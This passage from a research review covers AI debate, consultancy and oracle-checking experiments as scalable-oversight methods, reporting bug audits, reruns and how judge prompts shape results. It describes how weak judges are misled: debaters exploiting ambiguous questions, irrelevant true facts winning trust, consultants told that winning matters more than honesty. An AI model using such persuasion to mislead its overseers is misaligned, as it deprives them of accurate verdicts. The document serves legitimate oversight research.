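Only the 70B judge's results with one and two queries exceed both margins. These margins are probably too wide, because the judges read the same transcripts under every budget, and comparing verdicts on each transcript would usually give a more precise estimate. However, all the questions come from three worlds, so the results might not carry over to others.

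The difference between the two judges is much clearer. Without queries, the 8B judge chose the wrong side almost ten times as often as the 70B judge after reading the same debates.

The 70B judge's perfect score with 20 queries is weak evidence that the queries helped. A judge with the 1.9% error rate this one had without queries would have about a 48% chance of getting 39 independent debates right. The formula also gives the perfect score a standard error of zero, which is absurd, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

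### Two explanations for the extra mistakes

The author read the debates that each judge had got right without queries and wrong with them, and found two main patterns.

In the first, which accounted for about 60% of these debates for the 70B judge, the judge checked a roughly true statement by the debater with the correct answer and got back a "no". In the report's example, the judge asked whether the text states that a body called the Directorate paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The description mentions the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the answer was "no", which made a mostly accurate debater look dishonest.

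This mistake is easy to make because the query combines two claims, that the Directorate paid and that nobody objected, and one reply has to cover both. Only a judge with several queries could ask about them separately. The required wording is also ambiguous, because when someone asks whether a text supports a claim it never mentions, "no" is a natural way to say that it doesn't. The oracle's instructions reserved "no" for claims that the text contradicts, so the correct reply about the dispute was "not addressed".

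In the second pattern, which made up about 80% of the cases for the 8B judge, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the debater with the wrong answer, and then trusted that debater. One question was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. Suppose the debater with the wrong answer says the Confederacy kept control of the mountain passes, and the judge checks this with the oracle, which confirms it. That fact doesn't answer the question, but it makes the debater look reliable.

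The author thought the first pattern was mainly a flaw in the experiment's design and noted that the second was already fairly rare with the 70B judge. The author left open whether either was a real weakness of debate, and pointed out that people also misread fact checks and trust irrelevant truths, so a more capable judge might make the same mistakes.

### The audit and the reruns

Maiorino, in *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes*, reports follow-up experiments carried out with the original author. The researchers first audited the code and found two serious bugs. The program had changed every "not addressed" into "no", and it had garbled nearly every query before sending it to the oracle. The oracle may therefore have correctly replied "not addressed" about the Directorate before the program changed the reply to "no". The researchers retracted their conclusions about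 why the judges had failed. Ambiguous queries are still a problem for anyone building an oracle, but the April results are no longer good evidence of how much harm such queries do.

The effect itself did not disappear when the researchers fixed the bugs.

| Experiment | Rise in wrong verdicts with a few queries | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, reanalyzed | 7.2 points | 4.6 to 10.2 |
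| Same transcripts, bugs fixed | 3.4 points | 1.3 to 5.9 |
| New debates, four judges, two queries | 3.9 points | 2.2 to 5.7 |
| Those debates again, two judges, one query | 3.8 points | 1.8 to 5.8 |
| New worlds, seven mostly stronger judges, one query | 0.77 points | 0.43 to 1.10 |

The second experiment included a placebo, in which the judge went through extra turns that contained no information, and this alone raised the error rate by 1.6 points. When the researchers showed the same queries and replies to a fresh judge as a neutral table, much of the harm went away. So part of the problem seems to come from the conversation with the oracle, or from the judge's attachment to the questions it has already asked, and not just from bad answers. The original results were U-shaped because the judge improved with larger numbers of queries, but that improvement did not reappear.

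The third experiment corrected another flaw in the April debates, which was that each debater knew the opponent's case in advance. But it introduced a new flaw. The program was supposed to judge each debate again with the answers' positions swapped, and it didn't swap them. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated a rise of 4.6 points. They chose the adjustment after the run but before looking at the results by position.

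Maiorino concludes that the harm is small for strong judges and occurs mostly in weaker ones. The last experiment supports this. Without queries, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 21% of questions and the other six judges on 0.2% to 2.9%, so Haiku made about 70% of the errors in that condition. But in the fourth experiment, the rise was 5.3 points for Qwen3.8, a very large recent model, and only 2.3 points, not distinguishable from zero, for the older Llama 3.3 70B. The last experiment also changed the worlds, the debaters and the oracle, so the judges' ability may not be the only reason for the smaller effect.

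Even the 0.77 points are uncertain. A filter was meant to block queries that asked the oracle for the answer, but about one in ten of the queries it let through broke, or may have broken, that rule. In the worst case, the effect would disappear if such queries had changed the verdict in 0.25% of sessions. With two queries there was no clear rise, and with six the error rate had returned to its starting level.

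### What 98% accuracy without any checks shows

In the April experiment, the 70B judge was right 98% of the time with no queries, no verified quotes and no knowledge of the invented world. This is surprisingly high compared with the 76% that GPT-4-Turbo reached with verified quotes in the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues.

The report has no result for a naive judge, who sees only the question and answers, so we can't tell how much of the 98% came from the debate. The wording of the answers may itself hint at which one is correct. In the blockade example, the correct answer is 48 words long and includes a date (iron output passed the old bronze output by Year 6) and a percentage (the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue). The wrong answer is 29 words long and has no figures. A judge who always chose the more detailed answer would get this question right without reading the debate. If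 the other questions are similar, a naive judge might score 90%, and debate would have added only eight points. One example can't show how common the pattern is, but running the judge on only the questions and answers would have tested this with little compute.

The sample debate suggests another reason for the high score. The debater with the wrong answer never concedes it, but accepts its opponent's evidence that iron output overtook bronze and that the Confederacy lost toll revenue. It calls the first fact misleading and the second a temporary setback. Since both sides agree on these facts, the judge doesn't need an oracle to check them. A more ruthless debater could have denied them, and the author suspected that the 70B model might be too weak to argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

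Queries also can't help much when judges already score high without them. In the last follow-up experiment, judges were wrong on 4.34% of questions after reading only the debate, and on 0.59% after reading only the description of the world. Even perfect use of the oracle could hardly have raised the debate-only judges' accuracy by more than four percentage points. Judges who read both the description and the debate were wrong on 2.41%, so the debate made fully informed judges about four times as likely to err. Maiorino reports no naive-judge score for this experiment either.

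### Who chooses what to check

In theory, a judge should need very few checks. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made up of m simple logical steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step it is, which takes log₂(m) bits, then reads the claimed result and the two inputs:

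bits the judge reads = log₂(m) + 3

For a computation of about a million steps, that is 23 bits.

This works because the debater who knows where the error is chooses what the judge checks. In the invented-worlds experiments, the judge had to choose what to check without knowing the world. The proof also assumes perfect debaters and a dispute that comes down to one faulty step, but a question such as whether a blockade "ultimately" strengthened a country may not come down to any single fact. Letting each debater nominate one claim for the oracle to check would still be easy, and it might prevent many of the irrelevant queries.

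### Tools for the debaters instead

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) used 100 grade-school math problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. Two of the five debater setups had a calculator. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had no calculator but could read the whole problem.

For their main measure, the researchers had a model argue for the correct answer in one run and the wrong answer in another, scored it on how far the judge came to believe it, and subtracted the second score from the first. A higher difference means a greater advantage to telling the truth. They did not use judge accuracy as the main measure because, they point out, current models usually choose the correct answer when free to choose, so a judge who believes whatever a model says would score well today while providing no oversight.

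Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format, compared with 1.24 for a naive judge. For the naive judge, and for debates in which both debaters write at the same time, the score equals 4p − 2, where p is the average probability that the judge gives the correct answer. Debate therefore raised that probability from about 81% to 85% or 86%. This is a modest gain, and Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as a small demonstration.

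It is weak evidence about tools. Because the debaters would have calculators, the prompt for generating wrong solutions specified conceptual mistakes rather than arithmetic errors, so a calculator would rarely have settled the dispute. The averages also combine debaters with and without calculators.

Consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37, far below the naive judge. A model that made a single argument, with no questions from the judge, scored 1.23. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, which would fit the harm from extra turns in the oracle experiments. But some of the drop may come from differences in the prompts. The consultant's prompt says that convincing the judge is its sole goal and that it doesn't matter whether its arguments are correct. The model making a single argument got the debaters' prompt, which tells it to expect an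 opponent.

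## Judges who can see the whole problem: Google DeepMind's 2024 comparison

Sudhir and colleagues let their judge read the whole math problem, so the debaters had no evidence that the judge couldn't see. A year earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had compared tasks with and without hidden evidence on a much larger scale. Their paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, covers nine tasks with 128 questions each, and the experiments took about five million calls to language models.

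### Nine tasks and four judges

In three of the tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, the judge and debaters saw the same material, so the debaters could help only by reasoning better or knowing more than the judge.

| Task | Questions | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
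| GPQA with explanations | Very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the correct answer |
| GPQA | The same kind of science questions | Nothing |
| MMLU | High-school and college questions in many subjects | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tend to attract common falsehoods | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | Nothing |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math, with two short programs as the answers | Nothing |
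| MMMU | College-level questions with images | Nothing |

The researchers used GPQA twice to compare a hidden and a visible version of the same material. In PrOntoQA, a puzzle might state that Fae is a cat, give some rules about cats, and ask whether Fae is herbivorous. The correct answer is a chain of reasoning, and the wrong answer is a copy of it with "is" changed to "is not".

Every question had two possible answers. Khan and colleagues had kept the most tempting wrong option for QuALITY, but for other multiple-choice datasets the DeepMind researchers generally picked a wrong option at random. A random option may be easy to rule out, in which case debate can help less.

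Gemini Pro 1.5 was both the debater and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Debates lasted three rounds, and for each argument the debater wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive.

### Where debate helped

The naive judge is the judge answering alone. Unlike in tests where evidence is hidden, here it sees the whole problem, so its score measures how often it can solve the problem. If the judge scores no higher after a debate, it gains nothing from listening. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy alone.

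| Judge | Hidden text | Visible text | Visible image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

The hidden-text results extend the 2024 finding on QuALITY to other texts and other models. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, still did best when it read the text itself, so debate was an inferior substitute for access to the text.

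On the visible text problems, the DeepMind researchers think GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges. They consider Gemma 7B too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 is the same model as the debaters, so there is no gap between them for debate to close. The two more informative judges produced one small gain and one null result. The gain is not very convincing, because if debate had no effect, at least one of four independent tests would still produce a p-value of 0.037 or lower about 14% of the time.

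The judge's ability may explain some of this. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beats consultancy on problems the judge can see in full, once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

In the DeepMind study, debate beat consultancy on both the hidden and the visible text problems. According to the main text, consultancy was also significantly worse than debate on the image problems, but an appendix excludes them from the comparisons with a low p-value. The image problems come from only one task with 128 questions, so a difference of several points could easily be due to chance.

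Debate's lead over consultancy may also be partly due to the amount of text the judge could read. The DeepMind prompts limited each debater and consultant to 150 words per turn, so over three rounds the judge could read 900 words of debate but only 450 from a consultant. Earlier studies had avoided this difference by giving consultants twice as many words as each debater. The extra text probably didn't matter much, because cutting both protocols from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy.

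### Settings and prompts

Besides changing the number of rounds, the researchers had debaters submit their first draft instead of the best of four, showed the judge up to six sample debates, and let one debater read the other's argument before replying. None of these changes made a significant difference to accuracy, but the tests could have missed small effects. The five visible text tasks have 640 questions in total. At an accuracy of 80%, two independent samples of that size would have to differ by more than four points for the difference to be statistically significant. Using the same questions in both conditions makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive.

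Unexpectedly, asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. The researchers suspect that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning pays less attention to the debaters' reasoning, which may be better than its own.

The researchers also tested whether more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate, as Khan and colleagues had found. They rated five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-four, on single opening arguments. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters. On the visible-text tasks, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less, perhaps because a judge who can see the problem depends less on what the debaters tell it.

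None of these tests reworded the instructions, though one of the researchers later said that wording probably matters. In the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of the group's research, Nasir asked whether the models had seen the test questions in training. The researcher answered that the team had probably not checked this in any depth, but that it couldn't be the main reason debate showed no advantage, because no method scored close to 100%. The researcher suspected that the prompts were "a bigger deal" and added that almost any experiment is open to this kind of criticism.

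The prompts give some grounds for that suspicion. The researchers adapted them from Khan and colleagues and kept the line telling consultants, but not debaters, that winning matters more than absolute honesty. When the judge can see the whole problem, the instructions for questioning a consultant still warn about unverified quotes, although there is no text to quote from. Both the line and the warning could have made consultancy look worse than it is.

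### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

The DeepMind researchers say consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Fabien Roger had already objected to comparing debate with such a consultant in *Open consultancy* (2024), and proposed letting the consultant choose its answer and training it to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to argue for, even a consultant with bad intentions would learn to tell it, because lying would earn a lower score.

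A short calculation shows how much the choice of baseline matters. For a given question, let r be the chance that the judge accepts the best case for the right answer, and w the chance that the judge accepts the best case for the wrong one. With an assigned consultant, accuracy is the average of r and 1 − w. If r is 0.8 and w is 0.6, accuracy is 60%. But a consultant who knows both numbers and is free to choose would pick the right answer every time, because the judge is more likely to accept it. Roger would then adopt that choice without asking the judge again, so accuracy would be 100%. If r is 0.6 and w is 0.8, the assigned consultant scores 40% and the one who is free to choose scores zero. Roger accepts this, but points out that nobody who knew the judge was so easily misled would consult the AI on that question.

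Roger also argued that open consultancy can beat debate when nobody can predict exactly what will convince the judge. In one toy model, the persuasiveness of the right argument varies around a mean of ε, and that of the wrong one around −ε, both with standard deviation σ. The judge of a debate picks whichever argument happens to be more persuasive, so

debate accuracy = Φ(√2 × ε/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. If ε is a tenth of σ, debate is right only 56% of the time. An adviser who can't foresee the random variation, but knows that the right answer is easier to defend on average, will always choose it. Roger put the probability that a trained open consultant would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY at 70%.

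In the model, an argument is equally persuasive whether or not the opposing one appears beside it. Roger calls this assumption somewhat unrealistic, and Akbir Khan, first author on the GPT-4 and Claude study, objected to it in a reply. Khan said he could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept either. In a debate, the judge sees both and can accept only one. Khan thought open consultancy was a reasonable baseline for research on AI systems that may be deliberately deceptive, but not for oversight of systems that know far more than the judge.

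There are also practical reasons for assigning the wrong answer half the time. In another reply to Roger, a researcher who had used that design pointed out that judges may stop checking an adviser who is usually right. Experimenters could keep them attentive by focusing on the cases where the adviser is wrong, but that would bring the odds back toward fifty-fifty. Assigning sides also gives experimenters as many wrong arguments as right ones to study. The researcher agreed that open consultancy was a good idea but thought it should be compared with an open form of debate.

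### When the models choose their answers

The DeepMind researchers included open consultancy and open debate, but generated no new arguments for either. For open consultancy, they kept the existing transcripts in which the consultant was assigned the same answer the model gave when asked directly. For open debate, they marked the debater defending the model's own answer as the protagonist. Open debate therefore uses essentially the same transcripts as ordinary debate, and its overall accuracy is almost identical.

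In the first version of these results, the program mistakenly used the judge model's answers instead of the consultant's to decide which side the consultant would have chosen. The researchers found the bug because Roger pointed out that weak judges would apparently have done better by simply trusting the consultant. In July 2024 they published revised charts that showed higher judge accuracy in open consultancy.

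In the corrected results, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of visible text questions and 71% of image questions. A judge who always agreed with it would get the same scores. In open consultancy, judges usually agreed with it, whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected more of its correct answers but also many more of its wrong ones.

Which protocol scores higher therefore depends on how often the model is right. If s is the share of questions on which it chooses correctly, a is the judge's accuracy on those questions and b is the judge's accuracy on the others, then

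overall accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

As an invented example, suppose a is 95% and b is 20% in open consultancy, and a is 85% and b is 60% in open debate.

| How often the model chooses correctly | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 86% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 72.5% |

With a model that is right 88% of the time, consultancy gives higher accuracy than debate, even though the judge misses four out of five of the model's mistakes. In the actual hidden-text results, accuracy was also higher in open consultancy than in open debate. On problems the judge could see in full, the two were about equal for the strongest judge, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

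So Roger was right that an adviser who is wrong half the time makes debate look better than it is, at least if the aim is to get correct answers from today's models. For training, though, the important cases are those where the model is wrong, because a judge who approves a wrong answer rewards the model for it. The DeepMind researchers emphasize this, and their results favor debate in those cases. But there are few of them, since the model would have chosen wrongly on only about 46 of the 384 hidden-text questions.

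These results don't test Roger's proposal, because nobody trained the consultant to convince the judge, and it chose its answers without that goal. In a comment on the post about *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger described open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes rather than to catch its mistakes. The open question for Roger is whether a model trained to convince the judge would keep arguing for what it believes or switch to whichever answer is easier to defend.

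### Is a hidden text a fair substitute for greater ability?

The DeepMind researchers added problems that the judge can see in full because they expect future systems to surpass people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, not just to have read a document that people haven't. They also doubt that QuALITY tests what makes debate interesting. In the study by Khan and colleagues, further rounds didn't help model judges, and quotes alone worked better than quotes with arguments. The quote checker may therefore improve accuracy more than the debaters' criticism of each other does. People who supervise a more capable system may have no such checker.

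Khan and colleagues defended hiding the text partly by citing their tests on other datasets, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate did no better in these tests than letting the judge answer alone, which fits their view that such a judge can ignore the debaters. But the judge was the same model as the debaters, so the tests can't show that hiding the text is a good substitute for a difference in capability.

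The DeepMind study addresses that gap by using judges weaker than the debaters. Most of them gained little or nothing from debate when they could see the whole problem, so researchers who hide the text have chosen the condition in which debate works best. The weak judges still had mistakes to correct, which makes it harder to dismiss the results by saying they didn't need help.

The types of mistakes also differ. In the final human trial by Khan and colleagues, debates usually went wrong because the side with the correct answer quoted badly. The DeepMind researchers examined 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly even though it could see the whole problem, 12 on PrOntoQA logic puzzles and 12 on TruthfulQA questions. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge itself had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's reasoning.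 On TruthfulQA, the most common problem was an ambiguous question, and in 6 of the 12 debates the debater with the wrong answer had interpreted the ambiguity in its own favor.

A debater who quotes the wrong lines can learn to choose better ones, but better quotes don't help a judge who can't recognize a logical error when someone points it out. Hiding a text from the judge is therefore a reasonable way to simulate a lack of knowledge, but not an inability to follow the reasoning. However, twelve puzzles are a small sample, and the judge was as capable as the debaters.

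The results might differ with better judges. The DeepMind researchers suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to assess debates, which would favor the judge working alone. They suggest training judges to assess debates, as Arnesen and colleagues did on QuALITY.

### Later tests on visible problems

A smaller experiment on 100 grade-school math problems produced similar results with different models. It used seven debaters and four judges, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, and each debater made a single argument. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and didn't consistently beat the judge working alone. More persuasive debaters didn't make the judges more accurate. The persuasiveness ratings depended heavily on the judge. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven debaters, while GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked itself first.

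Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used much harder questions and didn't assign sides. They asked two strong models each question and kept the 620 questions that exactly one model answered correctly, so the debater with the wrong answer was defending an answer it had chosen itself. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker.

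The researchers compared debate with two other protocols. In double consultancy, the two models argue without seeing each other's case. In disagreement resolution, which the researchers devised, the models look for the specific point on which they disagree, and either can adopt the other's answer. Debate and disagreement resolution ran for up to five turns.

| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
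|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the more accurate model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Judges scored far higher with debate than alone because the debate narrowed each question's several options to two, one of which was always correct. Guessing between those two would give 50% accuracy, and judges did no better on average, so the debate's arguments didn't help them choose overall.

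Debate did worse than double consultancy in 8 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and dataset, although Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive protocols generally beat double consultancy. Their claim is true of disagreement resolution. In the study by Arnesen and colleagues, debate led double consultancy by two points when the story was hidden from the judge. Here it was almost eight points behind, so the exchange between the debaters seems to have confused weak judges on these problems. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

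Disagreement resolution had the highest average of the three protocols, but the judge contributed very little to it. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. The judge's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on whether the models persuade each other of the right answer, much as the accuracy of a judge who trusts an open consultant depends on the consultant. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest and acknowledge that dishonest ones could defeat the protocol.

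## Rewording the judge's prompt: a 2026 experiment on code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues also let the models choose their positions, but they kept the debate. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge, who can see the whole problem, labels the solution correct or incorrect. Developers could use these labels as rewards in training, so *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether the critic makes them more accurate. The researchers also had the judge reread the same debates with much of its prompt removed, which makes this one of the few direct tests of how the judge's instructions affect the results.

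### A critic who may agree

The critic reasons about the solution and commits to a position before the speeches begin. The proposer and critic then make two speeches each, writing at the same time, and neither may change sides. Their prompt describes a "collaborative" review that both can win. The critic wins by agreeing with a correct solution or disagreeing with a wrong one, so it has no reason to attack a solution it thinks is right.

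The researchers compared this with three simpler formats. In open consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution with no critic. In the answer-only format, the judge reads just the problem and the solution. In opening-only debate, the judge also reads the critic's initial assessment, but no later speeches. The judge almost always saw the same solution in every format, so differences in its labels come from the other text it read.

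The experiment used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Hidden tests can grade solutions to the programming problems. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid, and every cell must be right.

An earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, from February 2026, shows why a reliable answer key matters. It tested similar debates, partly on Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. With debate, the judge approved 90% of the solutions the benchmark marked wrong, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. The researchers later blamed the benchmark. One task asked for a series with one value for each date in a range, including both ends. January 1 to 10 should give ten values, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the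 judge approved them, but they failed the test. An automated review found problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

### Macro-F1

The proposers were right about 60% to 74% of the time, so a judge who approved everything would have looked fairly accurate. The researchers therefore scored judges with macro-F1, which averages two scores, one for correct solutions and one for wrong ones. Each is calculated as

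F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

When the judge is scored on finding correct solutions, a hit is a correct solution it approves, a false alarm is a wrong one it approves, and a miss is a correct one it rejects. When it is scored on finding wrong solutions, a hit is a wrong solution it rejects, a false alarm is a correct one it rejects, and a miss is a wrong one it approves.

Suppose two judges label 100 solutions, 70 of them correct. Judge A approves all 100. Judge B approves 50 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones.

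| | Accuracy | F1, correct solutions | F1, wrong solutions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 140/170 = 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Judge B | 70% | 100/130 = 0.77 | 40/70 = 0.57 | 0.67 |

Both judges are right 70 times, but only Judge B can tell the solutions apart at all.

### Results for five pairings

In each pairing, the debaters solved more problems than the judge did alone. The difference was about 9 to 13 percentage points on code and much larger on the logic puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 and debate's lead in hundredths, which the paper calls points.

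| Debaters and judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
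| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in three pairings. In the other two, the experiment was large enough to make a lead of more than three to five points unlikely. Debate did better here on problems the judge can see than in the 2024 paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, although the debaters in that paper always took opposite sides.

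Where debate helped, it mostly reduced how often the judge approved wrong solutions. The three judges made this mistake on 16% to 28% of all problems with a consultant and on 8% to 19% with a debate. They rejected correct solutions about equally often in both settings. Those rejections do less harm in training than wrong approvals, because they only withhold a reward.

The researchers also checked whether debate did better only because it used a second model. On code, they had two consultants each solve the problem and defend their own solution. Using two consultants instead of one made no significant difference to the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score and lowered the smaller Qwen judge's score by 5.6 points.

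### Four blocks of instructions

While reading the code debates, the researchers noticed that the Qwen3.5-35B judge sometimes approved a correct solution after the critic's opening but rejected it after the full debate, even though both debaters said it was correct. In one case, the judge claimed that a program would corrupt its data by writing to position −1 of a list, which in Python is the last element, but the line directly above prevents this. The judge then traced the program twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

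The researchers suspected that the judge's prompt was encouraging it to invent bugs. They removed four blocks of instructions:

- The block on mandatory verification makes the judge choose an example and trace the code "step by step with that input" before deciding.
- The block on self-defense bias tells the judge to treat the proposer's defense as "potentially biased".
- The block on the standard of proof says that to reject a solution, the judge needs "a concrete failing input with a traced wrong output".
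- The verdict guidance tells the judge to "lean toward" approval when in doubt.

Of the four blocks, the warning about bias makes the judge more suspicious of the proposer, but the standard of proof and the verdict guidance make a solution harder to reject. The original prompt also has a block on independent verification, which the paper doesn't list among the four, so the simpler prompt may still have told the judge to trace the code.

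The researchers kept the solutions and speeches and reran only the judge, using both the original judge and Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. This gives a cleaner comparison than most prompt experiments in this field, because the wording of the judge's prompt can't have affected the debate. The table shows debate's lead over consultancy in each case.

| Judge | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
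|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 points | 1.9 points (p = 0.12) |

Removing the four blocks halved debate's lead with the smaller judge, and with the larger judge the lead was no longer statistically significant. The scores behind this table show that the simpler prompt did not make debate worse, though the table alone might suggest that it did.

| What the judge reads | 35B, original | 35B, simpler | 122B, original | 122B, simpler |
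|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

Debate scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout. Almost all the change was in the formats without a critic, where the smaller judge gained more than eight points with the simpler prompt. The original prompt had exaggerated debate's advantage by making the judge perform worse in the comparison conditions. The researchers consider 7.3 points the fairer estimate of that advantage for this pairing.

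An experimenter who tried only one prompt could not have discovered this. It is also a reason to check the baseline in other studies. In the GPT-4 and Claude study by Khan and colleagues, for example, the model judge did little better than chance after consultancy.

### Why the simpler prompt helped

According to the paper, the original instructions led the smaller judge to overrule correct proposers. The invented bug is consistent with this, but the paper's error counts suggest that it explains only part of the improvement under the simpler prompt. With the original prompt and a consultant, the judge rejected a correct solution on 3.5% of all problems and approved a wrong one on 16.0%. If the simpler prompt had prevented every rejection of a correct solution and changed nothing else, macro-F1 would have risen from about 0.69 to 0.73. It rose to 0.77, so the judge must also have caught more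 wrong solutions.

The two blocks that favored approval could explain this. A judge that must produce a failing input before rejecting a solution, and that leans toward approval when in doubt, will approve solutions it suspects are wrong. The researchers removed all four blocks together, so they can't tell which one mattered.

The debate scores may have stayed level because the judge mostly adopted the critic's verdict, which would leave its other instructions with little effect. Scoring the critic's decisions to agree or disagree as if they were a judge's gives a macro-F1 of about 0.86, calculated from the critic's error counts. In all three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own score.

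### A judge that needed the longer prompt

The researchers also tried the simpler prompt on gpt-oss-20B, and here it lowered every score.

| What the judge reads | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.792 | 0.723 |
| Consultancy | 0.777 | 0.753 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 0.769 | 0.707 |
| Debate | 0.787 | 0.732 |

Part of the drop comes from formatting. The judge had to return its verdict in a form that a program could read, and in debates the share of readable verdicts fell from over 99% to 87%. The deleted blocks had apparently helped this model follow the format, although that wasn't their purpose. So a prompt change can affect a judge's measured score even when the judge is no better or worse at finding the correct answer.

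Debate had no significant lead over consultancy under either prompt, so the finding that debate doesn't help this judge on code seems fairly secure. The researchers did not try the simpler prompt on the smallest Qwen judge or on the logic puzzles. The puzzle judges also had a demanding prompt, which required them to work out either the full expected grid or at least eight facts about it before relying on the debate. A shorter prompt might reduce debate's lead there too.

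### A better critic and a judge who checks

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of treating them as testimony to summarize.

The first three columns of numbers show how often judges mislabeled a solution. The last two show how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' explanations and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code or testing a rule on the examples.

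| Judge | Judge's errors, answer only | Critic's errors | Judge's errors after debate | Checking, consultancy | Checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22% | 11% | 12% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 9% | 8% | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 37% | 22% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 20% | 17% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 24% | 22% | 67% | 53% |

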